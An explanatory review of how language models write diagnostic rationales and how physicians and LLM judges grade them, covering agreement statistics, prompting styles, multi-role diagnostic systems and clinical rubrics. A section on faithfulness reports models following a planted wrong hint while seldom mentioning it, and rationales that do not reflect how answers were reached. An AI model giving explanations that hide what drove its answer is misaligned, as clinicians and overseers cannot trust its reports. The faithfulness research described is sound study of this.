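# Diagnostic reasoning written by large language models, and the cost of having physicians grade it

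## What a diagnostic rationale is and how its quality is measured

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take a description of a patient, name a likely diagnosis and write out the reasons for it. That explanation, meant for a person to read, is called a diagnostic rationale. Until recently, researchers relied on physicians to judge the quality of rationales. Because physicians' time is expensive, many research groups now use a second LLM to grade them.

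*Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) uses the following case. An 80-year-old woman breaks her left hip in a fall, and surgeons implant a prosthesis the next day. Shortly after the operation she suddenly becomes breathless. She is drowsy and bluish, and knows who she is but little else. Her temperature is 38.6 °C, her pulse 135, and her blood oxygen saturation 81% on room air. Her chest has several petechiae (pinpoint spots of bleeding under the skin).

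A model could answer only "fat embolism", meaning that fat from the bone marrow has entered the patient's bloodstream and lodged in small vessels. The answer is correct, but a physician who doubts it has no reasoning to check. A rationale might say that the patient is short of breath after surgery on a long bone, which could mean a blood clot in the lung, a fat embolism, a heart attack, blood loss, anaphylaxis or a drug reaction, and that petechiae make fat embolism the most likely of these. The physician can then check whether the list leaves anything out, whether petechiae favour fat embolism, and whether this patient has them.

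### How physicians get from findings to a diagnosis

The list of candidate conditions in that rationale is called a differential diagnosis and is usually ranked by likelihood. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care*, a 2015 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, describes diagnosis as a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis and repeat these steps. As the list shrinks to one or two conditions, the clinician checks whether the leading candidate accounts for all the findings.

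Physicians reason both intuitively and analytically. Intuitive reasoning is fast pattern recognition, as when a clinician sees a bull's-eye rash and thinks of Lyme disease. An experienced physician may immediately connect the hip patient's recent bone surgery, confusion, breathlessness and petechiae. Analytical reasoning is slow and deliberate. The physician works out what findings each condition on the differential should produce and looks for them, or traces a mechanism, such as disturbed marrow releasing fat that blocks arteries in the lungs and lowers oxygen levels.

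Experts switch between the two modes, and the slow one does not guarantee a correct answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at removing biases has had inconsistent benefits. A long, analytical style therefore does not by itself make a rationale better.

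Bayesian reasoning puts numbers on the process. The clinician starts from a prior probability, roughly how common the disease is among similar patients, and revises it with each finding. How far a finding should move the estimate depends on its sensitivity (how often patients with the disease have the finding) and its specificity (how often patients without the disease lack it). For a finding that is present:

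posterior odds = prior odds × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Savage and colleagues wrote a rationale of this kind for the hip patient. It starts with a 0.05% probability of fat embolism, then raises it to 5% for the petechiae, 10% for the altered mental state and 60% for the recent surgery. By the formula, the first increase implies that petechiae are about 105 times as common in patients with fat embolism as in patients without it, and the second implies a factor of about two for the altered mental state. The figures illustrate the format, and most clinicians never calculate so formally. Still, unlike "more likely", a factor of 105 is specific enough for a physician to dispute, though readers may mistake made-up numbers for measured ones.

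### Rationales and reasoning traces

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, which may contain false starts, abandoned diagnoses and repeated checks. The rationale is the shorter explanation addressed to the reader, and it can differ from the trace. Users and researchers may not see the full trace. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) audited 14 models on medical questions in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, but they could not obtain the commercial models' reasoning text and had to work from the answers alone.

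Chain-of-thought prompting instructs a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. These steps are both the model's working and the reader's explanation, which makes the two hard to separate. With or without this prompting, if the rationale doesn't mention a blood clot, a grader who has only the rationale cannot tell whether the model dismissed that diagnosis for a good reason or never considered it.

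### Four questions about a rationale

People who ask whether a model "reasons well" about a patient may mean any of four things:

- Accuracy: is the diagnosis right?
- Soundness: are the rationale's facts and inferences medically correct, and does it cover what it should?
- Faithfulness: does the rationale reflect how the model reached its answer?
- Usefulness: does the rationale help the person who reads it?

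A rationale can reach the right diagnosis through unsound reasoning. Suppose a model wrote this about the hip patient: "She has a fever and a fast pulse. Fat embolism is a bone marrow infection that spreads through the blood, and her antibiotics have failed to control it. She most likely has a fat embolism." A grader who checks only the diagnosis would give it full marks. Yet fat embolism is not an infection, the case mentions no antibiotics, and the rationale ignores the petechiae. A reader who believed it might change the antibiotics while the patient ran short of oxygen. Savage and colleagues made a similar mistake in one of the example rationales they wrote for their prompts. They assigned the last probability, 55%, to the wrong disease, myocardial infarction, then correctly concluded in the next sentence that the patient has Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can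 follow an infarction.

There is evidence that correct diagnoses and good reasoning usually occur together. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on both, over 3,033 combinations of case and model, and found a correlation of 0.85 between the two scores. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring method, because reasoning had to closely match an expert panel's to score high, and an argument for the wrong disease can hardly do that. A match with the experts' text also doesn't show what produced the answer. For both reasons, the paper goes too far in concluding that the correlation rules out superficial pattern matching.

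That last point is called faithfulness. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested it on 100 medical exam questions with three commercial models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They collected each model's answer and reasoning steps, then redacted one step at a time and ran the model again. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed. In a second test, they added a hint naming a wrong option. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. The hint result is the stronger evidence because, as Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, removing a single step cannot distinguish a step the model never needed from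 one that repeats information still available elsewhere in the text.

Xu and colleagues edited the questions instead. In one that asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug. Across the models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such clinically meaningful edits changed neither the reasoning text nor the answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was often not an error. The problem is that the reasoning did not account for the edit. Most of these models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the 72.9% figure may not apply to the largest current systems.

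A correct answer does not show that the explanation is faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 exam questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than those of incorrect ones. One possible reason is that a model that can answer a question outright does not need the written steps to reach its answer.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that measuring faithfulness requires experiments like these, in which someone intervenes and observes what the model does. A physician or machine grading a finished rationale can judge its soundness and, to a degree, its usefulness, but not its faithfulness.

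Usefulness depends on the reader. In a separate part of their study, Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the same answers to patients' questions. The physicians scored logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The laypeople scored how easy each answer was to understand, how easy it was to act on, and how much they trusted it, so a fluent argument for the wrong disease could score well on all three.

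### Physicians and LLM judges

To grade a rationale, a physician reads the case and the rationale, then assigns a score, usually with a rubric, which is a fixed list of criteria with points or score levels. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes expert evaluation as both the de facto gold standard for medical language models and the bottleneck.

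An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade a text. The prompt typically contains the rubric and the text under review, and sometimes a reference rationale, which is a set of reasoning steps that medical experts wrote for the case. The judge returns a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two candidates. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 healthcare studies that used this method: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

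The usual way to validate a judge is to have physicians grade some of the same outputs and see how closely the scores match. The MedJUDGE review found that such validation was limited. Of its 49 studies, 13 used no human evaluators, and the other 36 used a median of three. The review also argues that a judge and the model under test may share the same gaps if they learned from similar data. High agreement can't distinguish a judge that graded accurately from one that missed what the other model missed. Agreement shows how closely two graders' scores match, but not whether either grader is right, even when both are physicians.

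### Agreement on pass or fail

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose a physician and an LLM judge each grade the same 100 rationales as pass or fail. The counts below come from a worked scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), with the labels changed to fit this example.

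| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Physician fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The graders agree on 85 + 5 = 90 rationales, so percentage agreement is 90%. Much of that would happen by luck. If each grader passed 90% of the rationales at random, both would pass about 81 and both would fail about 1, for a chance agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the graders actually fill:

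kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa is low here because nearly all the agreement is on good rationales, which are easy to agree on when 90 out of 100 are good. The judge passed five of the ten rationales that the physician failed, which are false-lenient errors. It also failed five that the physician passed, which are false-strict errors. A judge that passed every rationale without reading it would also agree with this physician 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

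The same 90% agreement gives a higher kappa when passes and fails are more evenly mixed. If the graders both passed 45 rationales, both failed 45 and disagreed on ten, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.80. Kappa was also high in the study by Savage and colleagues, where two physicians marked the diagnoses of an older model, GPT-3.5, as right or wrong. Fewer than half of the diagnoses were right under most prompts, and the physicians agreed 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.93. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* keeps agreement at 88% over 60 examined eyes and gets a kappa of 0.18 when nearly all the shared verdicts are "yes", and 0.77 when "yes" and "no" are balanced.

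Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw. Shankar and Bangdiwala think it is and recommend the B-statistic instead, which is 0.88 for the table above. For grading rationales, that value overstates the judge's performance, because the judge passed half of the bad ones. But kappa falls when failures are rare, even if the judge is no worse at spotting them, so kappas from samples with different failure rates are hard to compare. It is safest to publish the four counts, so that anyone can calculate the share of failures the judge missed.

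The gap between raw agreement and kappa can also depend on which cases each measure includes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a general benchmark in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers. The judge with the highest kappa, 0.511, had a raw agreement of 0.849. But the raw agreement leaves out pairs that people had called a tie, so some of the gap probably reflects the missing ties rather than the correction for chance.

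### Agreement on scores

Many rubrics yield points instead of a pass or fail. Researchers then often report a correlation, which shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves and Spearman's uses their rank order; both reach 1 at most. Neither registers a constant difference between graders. Take six invented rationales, scored from 1 to 5:

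| Rationale | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge's score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The correlation is 1, yet the graders never give the same score. If 4 is the pass mark, the physician passes only F, while the judge passes D, E and F. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using correlation in place of a measure of agreement.

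The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the rationales, as opposed to differences between graders and random error. Its two main versions are consistency, which ignores a constant offset between graders and gives 1 for the table above, and absolute agreement, which counts the offset as disagreement and gives 0.69. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains, for a different kind of rating, that consistency is enough for ranking but a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. A developer who wants to know which of two models writes better rationales can use a judge that always scores one point high, but a hospital that releases only rationales scoring 4 or more must first subtract the extra point. That correction is a simple form of calibration, which means adjusting a judge's instructions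 or scores to match physicians' scores on a sample that both have graded.

An ICC can also describe either a single grader's scores or the average of several graders' scores, and the average has a higher ICC whenever the graders agree at all. If one physician's scores have an ICC of 0.50, the average of five physicians' scores has an ICC of about 0.83. Comparing a judge's single-grader ICC with the ICC of a panel's average would be biased in the panel's favor.

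Mean absolute error is the average distance between two graders' scores, ignoring which is higher. In the table it is 1 point. Its advantage is that it uses the rubric's units, but like percentage agreement, it can look good for a judge that gives every rationale the same score. Suppose physicians give 90 rationales a 4 and ten dangerous ones a 2. A judge that always answers "4" misses all ten dangerous rationales, yet its mean absolute error is only 0.2 points.

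## How a model is made to write a diagnostic rationale

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes how likely every possible token is to come next, given all the text so far, and adds one of the likely ones. Developers can get it to produce a diagnostic rationale by writing a prompt that an explanation would naturally follow, by training the model to write out its working before it answers, or by running the model several times with a different task each time.

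### Prompting with worked examples

Savage and colleagues used prompts that open with an instruction and then give two exam questions, each followed by a short rationale that the researchers wrote. One question describes the hip patient with the fat embolism. The other describes a 55-year-old man with Dressler syndrome. He has a dry cough, severe chest pain and a fever two months after a heart attack. He also has a scratching sound over the heart and a widespread change in his electrocardiogram (ECG) called ST elevation. His level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is normal.

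The case to be diagnosed goes at the end of the prompt. Two examples come before it, each with a case, a few sentences about the findings, and a diagnosis, so the most probable continuation is another paragraph of findings and a diagnosis. Each token the model adds becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. Once it has written "The differential for this patient is", the names of diseases are very likely to follow. Because the diagnosis comes last, everything the model has written about the patient can influence it, but redaction experiments by Afolabi and colleagues suggest that much of that text often doesn't.

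Researchers call this few-shot prompting. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and works only while the examples are in the prompt. The examples mainly show the model what form to follow, while the content about a new patient has to come from the case and the model's training. If neither example mentions an alternative diagnosis, the model probably won't mention one either, and any marks a grader takes off for that omission are partly due to the prompt.

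### Five styles of rationale

Savage and colleagues wrote five prompts with the same two questions but different instructions and rationales. For the man with chest pain, they run as follows:

- **Plain chain of thought.** The instruction is "Provide a step-by-step deduction that identifies the correct response". The example mentions the recent heart attack, the new pain, the ECG and the scratching sound, then concludes that he has Dressler syndrome. It considers no other disease by name.
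- **Differential diagnosis.** The model must first build a differential and then deduce the answer. The example lists six candidates, including a new heart attack, a blood clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta, and uses the scratching sound and the ECG to choose among them.
- **Intuitive.** The model must use associations between diseases and their symptoms, signs and laboratory results. The example puts the findings into one sentence and names the disease they fit.
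- **Analytical.** The model must work out what is going wrong in the body. In the example, the heart attack leads to inflammation of the sac around the heart, which rubs against the lining of the lungs and explains both the sound and the ECG.
- **Bayesian.** The model must start from a prior probability and update it. The example gives Dressler syndrome 0.01% at first, 5% after the ECG and 10% after the scratching sound, and ends on the 55% that the researchers attached to the wrong disease.

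As with the hip patient, the researchers stated the Bayesian figures without calculating them from patient data. A model that imitates the example generates percentages the same way it generates the words around them, without a table of disease frequencies or a separate program to do the multiplication.

The researchers developed the prompts by testing versions on 95 other questions with GPT-3.5. Prompts worked better when they required steps without specifying them, and when they used one strategy instead of combining several. Because the researchers tuned the prompts only on GPT-3.5, the wording may not have been the best for GPT-4.

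### Did reasoning like a physician help?

The main test used 518 diagnostic questions from the US medical licensing exam. Savage and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options, so the models had to write their own answers. Two physicians graded each response without knowing which prompt had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4's interface returned errors on 20 questions, which left 498 for that model.

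| Prompt | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive | 48% | 77% |
| Analytical | 40% | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
| Bayesian | 42% | 72% |

GPT-3.5 scored only 31% when the prompt gave no examples and did not ask for steps, so plain chain of thought helped it considerably. The differential and analytical prompts reversed part of that gain, and both drops were statistically significant. For GPT-4, none of the differences from plain chain of thought was significant.

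The researchers also gave GPT-4 300 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which publishes long, unusually difficult cases for teaching. It diagnosed 38% correctly with the plain prompt and 34% with the differential prompt, again not a significant difference. Both models and the percentages are now out of date, but the experiment showed that a prompt can greatly change the style of a rationale without changing how often the diagnosis is right.

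Writing out a differential is supposed to help physicians, but it did not help GPT-4. Savage and colleagues offer three possible explanations. GPT-4 may work so differently from a physician that physicians' strategies don't help it. It may have reached its answers in some other way and then written them up in the requested style. Or it may already have been using all the useful information in the case descriptions, so a better prompt could not improve its answers.

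The last explanation is hard to accept for the NEJM cases, because GPT-4 got more than 60% of them wrong and later systems have done far better on the same series. The experiment cannot distinguish between the other two, because it compared finished answers without intervening on the reasoning. The authors still saw a use for the physician-style formats, since a physician can check a written argument for mistakes, and GPT-4's arguments contained many more mistakes when its diagnosis was wrong than when it was right.

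### Organizing the findings first

A prompt can also keep the same style of reasoning but have the model organize the case first. Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. In the baseline condition, the model read the case and reasoned step by step to a diagnosis. In the two-step condition, it first sorted the case into fixed categories, such as history, medications, symptoms, vital signs, laboratory results and imaging findings, and wrote "No information provided" where a category was empty. It then made the diagnosis using both the original text and its own summary.

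The two-step prompt got 195 diagnoses right (60.6%), against 182 for the baseline (56.5%). It got 27 cases right that the baseline missed, and missed 14 that the baseline got right. The improvement is modest, and with a p-value of 0.042, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, it is not very secure. When the model worked from the summary alone, accuracy fell to 56.2%. This suggests that either the summary lost some information or the benefit came from having the case in two forms.

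One case shows how sorting the findings might help. The patient had new neurological symptoms and a history of a recurrent rash, which a biopsy had identified as acute neutrophilic dermatosis, also known as Sweet's syndrome. In the baseline rationale, the model reinterpreted the rash as one typical of Behçet's disease and diagnosed Behçet's disease of the nervous system, without mentioning Sweet's syndrome. After sorting the findings, the model did not reinterpret the biopsy result and correctly diagnosed neuro-Sweet disease. It ranked Behçet's second because the patient had no mouth or genital ulcers.

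Sonoda and colleagues attribute the gain to a structure that mirrors clinical practice. But the two-step prompt also gave the model more text to work with and a second pass over the case. A fairer test of structure would also have had the model summarize the case without the categories.

### Training a model to reason before it answers

Recent models often need no such prompting, because their developers have trained them to write the reasoning trace described earlier before they answer. In a common version of this training, which uses reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, writing out its working each time. Software checks the final answers, and training makes the token sequences that led to correct ones more probable. Over many problems, steps that tend to produce correct answers, such as checking a result or dropping an approach that has failed, become more frequent.

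When the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess receives the same reward as a correct answer reached by careful deduction. The reward therefore does not directly train the model to make every step medically sound or to make the rationale match the trace.

The evidence that this training improves diagnosis is positive but uneven. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* compared seven models on 47 real hospital admission records. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, earned full marks on 30 records, and its base version, DeepSeek-V3, on 28. GPT-4o, used through Microsoft's Copilot, went from 21 to 30 with reasoning turned on. The differences across all seven models were not statistically significant, though with 47 records only a large difference would have reached significance.

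In April 2026, the journal *Science* published a larger set of experiments at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The experiments included real emergency department patients, whom an OpenAI reasoning model diagnosed at three points between triage and admission. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the model matched and often outperformed both the physicians and the older GPT-4.

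### MAI-DxO: one model playing five doctors

In most of these tests, the model receives a finished case description. A physician, however, has to decide what to ask and which medical tests to order, and the reasoning develops along the way. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which the company described in *Science* on 22 October 2026, works through a case in this way. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explains its design.

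MAI-DxO starts with two or three sentences about a patient from an NEJM case. A separate model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If MAI-DxO orders a test that the published case does not mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In pilot studies it had answered "Not Available", but this gave away which lines of inquiry were wrong. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none leaked the diagnosis.

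A single language model plays five roles:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between the leading candidates.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and for tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much.
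- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After the roles discuss the case, the system asks the patient questions, orders tests or, if its stated certainty is high enough, commits to a diagnosis. The answers or test results go back to the panel and start another round. As in the Bayesian prompt, the model asserts the probabilities, here by writing them as text in the role of Dr. Hypothesis.

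In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the roles, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, fixed on antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain scan and other costly tests, which brought the total to $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the roles, the same model raised the possibility of a poison within the hospital in the first round and asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed this, for a total cost of $795.

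That is a favourable example. Over all 304 cases, o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time, at an average cost of $7,850 in tests and visits. MAI-DxO running on o3 was right 81.9% of the time, at $4,735. The saving was statistically significant but the gain in accuracy was not. Running several panels in parallel and having another panel choose among their diagnoses did raise accuracy significantly, to 85.5%, at a cost of $7,184. Weaker models gained more from the roles, and the average improvement across models was 11 percentage points. The roles seem to make weaker models more disciplined. A strong reasoning model already has much of that discipline, and benefits mainly by ordering fewer unnecessary tests.

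The benchmark scores only the final diagnosis and the bill. Nobody graded the panel's discussion, so the panel's success does not show that Dr. Challenger's objections were medically sound or that they changed the outcome.

### AI Consilium: separate opinions and a vote

In October 2026, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, used roles to produce a written second opinion. Their cases are the same 300 NEJM cases that Savage and colleagues had used. They set aside 110 for physicians to rate and ran eight models on the other 190, with each model playing every part in its own panel. A report comes about in five steps:

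1. The model reads the case and picks between one and five specialties. It picked five, the maximum, for 83% of the panels.
2. For each specialty, it writes a separate opinion without access to the others.
3. It merges the opinions into a shared report.
4. In each role in turn, it votes on the report, and a "no" has to come with a criticism and a proposed change. The model then acts as moderator, checks the objections against the case and revises the report if necessary. Voting continues until every role accepts the report, the moderator finds nothing important to change, a revision repeats an earlier version, or five rounds have passed.
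5. A last call to the model receives the case, the opinions, the reviews and the latest report, and writes the final opinion, including any disagreement that remains.

The roles unanimously approved 40% of the reports in the first round and 98% by the end. This agreement is weak evidence that the reports were right, because the same model cast all the votes on a report. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles are simulated perspectives and may share the same errors. Longer discussions didn't produce better reports either. An LLM judge that the researchers had adjusted to physicians' ratings gave an average of 2.53 out of 3 to reports that finished after one round and 2.44 to those that took three or more. The lower score doesn't show that discussion does harm, because some models objected far more readily than others and so account for more of the long discussions. Qwen3.5-27B, for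 example, voted against every first draft in every role.

The researchers ran the whole procedure in two formats. The model wrote ordinary prose in the free-form version. In the structured version, it filled in set fields for the findings, the mechanisms involved, the differential with reasons, the plan and the conclusion, and it also received more detailed instructions on clinical reasoning. Structured reports scored slightly higher for seven of the eight models. GPT-5.6-Sol, the best model in the study, gained the most. Its average rose from 2.708 to 2.772, while its token use roughly doubled, from 65,200 to 132,100 per case. The choice of model made far more difference than the format, with about half a point between the best and worst models.

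Nearly all of the improvement was in the plan for further tests and treatment, which rose from 2.44 to 2.74 on average. The score for coherent reasoning stayed at 2.82, and the score for the differential fell from 2.81 to 2.77. On this evidence, structure makes a report more useful for deciding what to do next but doesn't improve the diagnostic argument. But the judge may have been unable to detect an improvement, because it had already given 90% of the reports full marks for coherence.

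The final structured reports scored about 0.3 points higher for coherence than the reasoning in the leading specialist's opinion. This gain can't be attributed to the discussion alone, because the final report also drew on several other opinions and used many more tokens. Bokov and colleagues did not test a single model drafting and revising by itself with the same number of tokens. They cite another benchmark of multi-agent systems, which found only moderate gains in accuracy over single models for more than ten times the tokens.

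### How accurate are current models on hard cases?

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the version of MAI-DxO in the *Science* paper correctly diagnosed 83% of the 304 NEJM cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), the system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the study's data indicate that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models.

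These physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would usually send such cases to a specialist or a team, so the result shows that the system beats a lone generalist at a specialist's task in a simulation. The models may also have memorized the NEJM cases, which are published and could have been in their training data. Nori and colleagues checked for this in the earlier version by holding back the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and found that accuracy held up.

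In the study by Savage and colleagues, GPT-4 had correctly diagnosed 38% of cases from the same series when given the full description. The two sets of cases are not identical and the grading differed, but a gap of 45 percentage points probably reflects real progress.

A good rationale needs more than the right final diagnosis. Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested the stages of clinical reasoning separately in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026). They gave 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. The models answered questions on the differential, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment as new information came in. Medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

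The models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. Their failure rate on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. They did not have to recover from these failures, because each case supplied the information for the next stage whatever the model had answered.

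Rao and colleagues also combined the stages into a single score. They plotted a model's accuracy in five areas as the corners of a pentagon and divided its area by that of a perfect pentagon. With accuracies a₁ to a₅ in order around the pentagon, this amounts to:

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Models optimized for reasoning averaged 0.76 and the others 0.67. The formula multiplies accuracies, which makes differences between models look bigger. A model that is 80% accurate in every area scores 0.64, and one that is 90% accurate scores 0.81. When individual questions were analyzed directly, the reasoning models led by about 4 percentage points. The study may understate what such models can do, because the researchers left optional reasoning settings off and the newest models tested date from late 2025.

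The 80% failure rate on differentials also reflects strict scoring. The questions told the models to select all the answers that apply, and any response that was not fully correct counted as a failure. A model that listed four of five expected diseases failed, as did one that listed all five and added a sixth. On the more forgiving measure of accuracy used in the paper's regression, differentials scored about 21 percentage points below final diagnoses. That is still a clear weakness in the part of a rationale that should tell a physician what else the patient might have. The failure rate can't establish Rao and colleagues' further claim that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", because it counts a list with one disease missing the same as a list with only one disease on it.

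## How physicians grade diagnostic reasoning and what they have found

Rao and colleagues could mark their models against an answer key because each question had a fixed set of right answers. There is no answer key for a written diagnostic argument, and two good physicians may argue quite differently about the same patient. Researchers have graded these arguments with instruments from medical education and from older tests of diagnostic software. The Bond score covers only the list of diagnoses, R-IDEA covers the written argument, and the structured-reflection rubric covers the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

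### The Bond score

Graders use the Bond score to rate how close a differential came to the patient's final diagnosis. The score is named after the first author on a 2012 evaluation of computer programs that suggest diagnoses. A list that contains the exact diagnosis scores 5, one with something very close scores 4, and one with nothing close scores 0. Researchers often report the share of lists that score 4 or 5.

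The position of the right answer on the list does not affect the score. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient infected with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, listed anthrax as the most likely diagnosis and the right infection third, and its list still scored 5.

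The grader also ignores the reasons for including a disease and whether the rest of the list makes sense. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this by having graders write their own differential for each case, then rate how appropriate and comprehensive the other lists were by comparison. Partial credit can also depend on the patient's treatment. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of emergency patients, a nearly correct diagnosis earns one point out of two if the difference would not have changed the treatment.

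### R-IDEA

R-IDEA grades the argument itself. Schaye, Miller and colleagues, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, designed it to give trainee physicians feedback on the notes they write when a patient enters hospital. The name is short for Revised-IDEA, and the letters stand for the four parts that earn points. Here is an invented rationale for the patient with the broken hip:

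> An 80-year-old woman suddenly became breathless soon after hip surgery and has acute respiratory failure. Fat embolism is the most likely cause because she has petechiae and a newly broken hip. A blood clot in the lung is less likely because her pulse is 135 and her oxygen saturation is only 81%.

| Part | What earns points | Score for this rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and precise terms that sum up the problem | 4 of 4 (hip surgery; breathlessness; "sudden"; "acute respiratory failure") |
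| Differential diagnosis | 1 for a vague or implied list, 2 for a list that names the diagnoses and ranks them | 2 of 2 |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 1 for one objective finding, 2 for two or more | 2 of 2 (petechiae; broken hip) |
| Alternative diagnosis explained | 1 for one objective finding, 2 for two or more | 2 of 2 (pulse; oxygen saturation) |

The total is 10 out of 10, but the last sentence is wrong. A fast pulse and low oxygen are typical of a blood clot in the lung, so they are not evidence against one. If the writer replaced that sentence with "A blood clot in the lung is less likely because it would not explain the petechiae," the argument would be sound, but it would cite only one finding against the clot, so the score would drop to 9.

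The scoring table only requires graders to count findings, though a strict grader might refuse to give points for a bad argument. Schaye and colleagues developed the instrument without access to the patients' full charts, so they checked whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. They intended supervising physicians to judge both.

R-IDEA works well for its original purpose. Three raters who scored the same 50 notes had an ICC of 0.84, and other faculty could use it after a 15-minute introduction. The 252 notes by 30 trainees averaged 5.75, and 53% reached 6, the cut-off for high quality. The trainees averaged 3.37 out of 4 for the summary but only 0.49 out of 2 for explaining alternatives. Schaye and colleagues think this is because the trainees spent little time on that part. If so, a physician can get a low score for leaving out reasoning they had done.

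### The structured-reflection rubric

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) adapted their rubric from an exercise that trains physicians to question their own diagnoses. The physician or model fills in a grid with three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as tests.

Each plausible candidate diagnosis earns up to 1 point. The findings in its favour earn 0 to 2 points depending on how correct they are, and so do the findings against it. The three candidates and their evidence are worth up to 15 points, while the final diagnosis is worth only 2. A grader who followed this rubric would give the invented rationale no points for its argument against a blood clot. The grid has room for only three diagnoses, so listing more earns no extra points.

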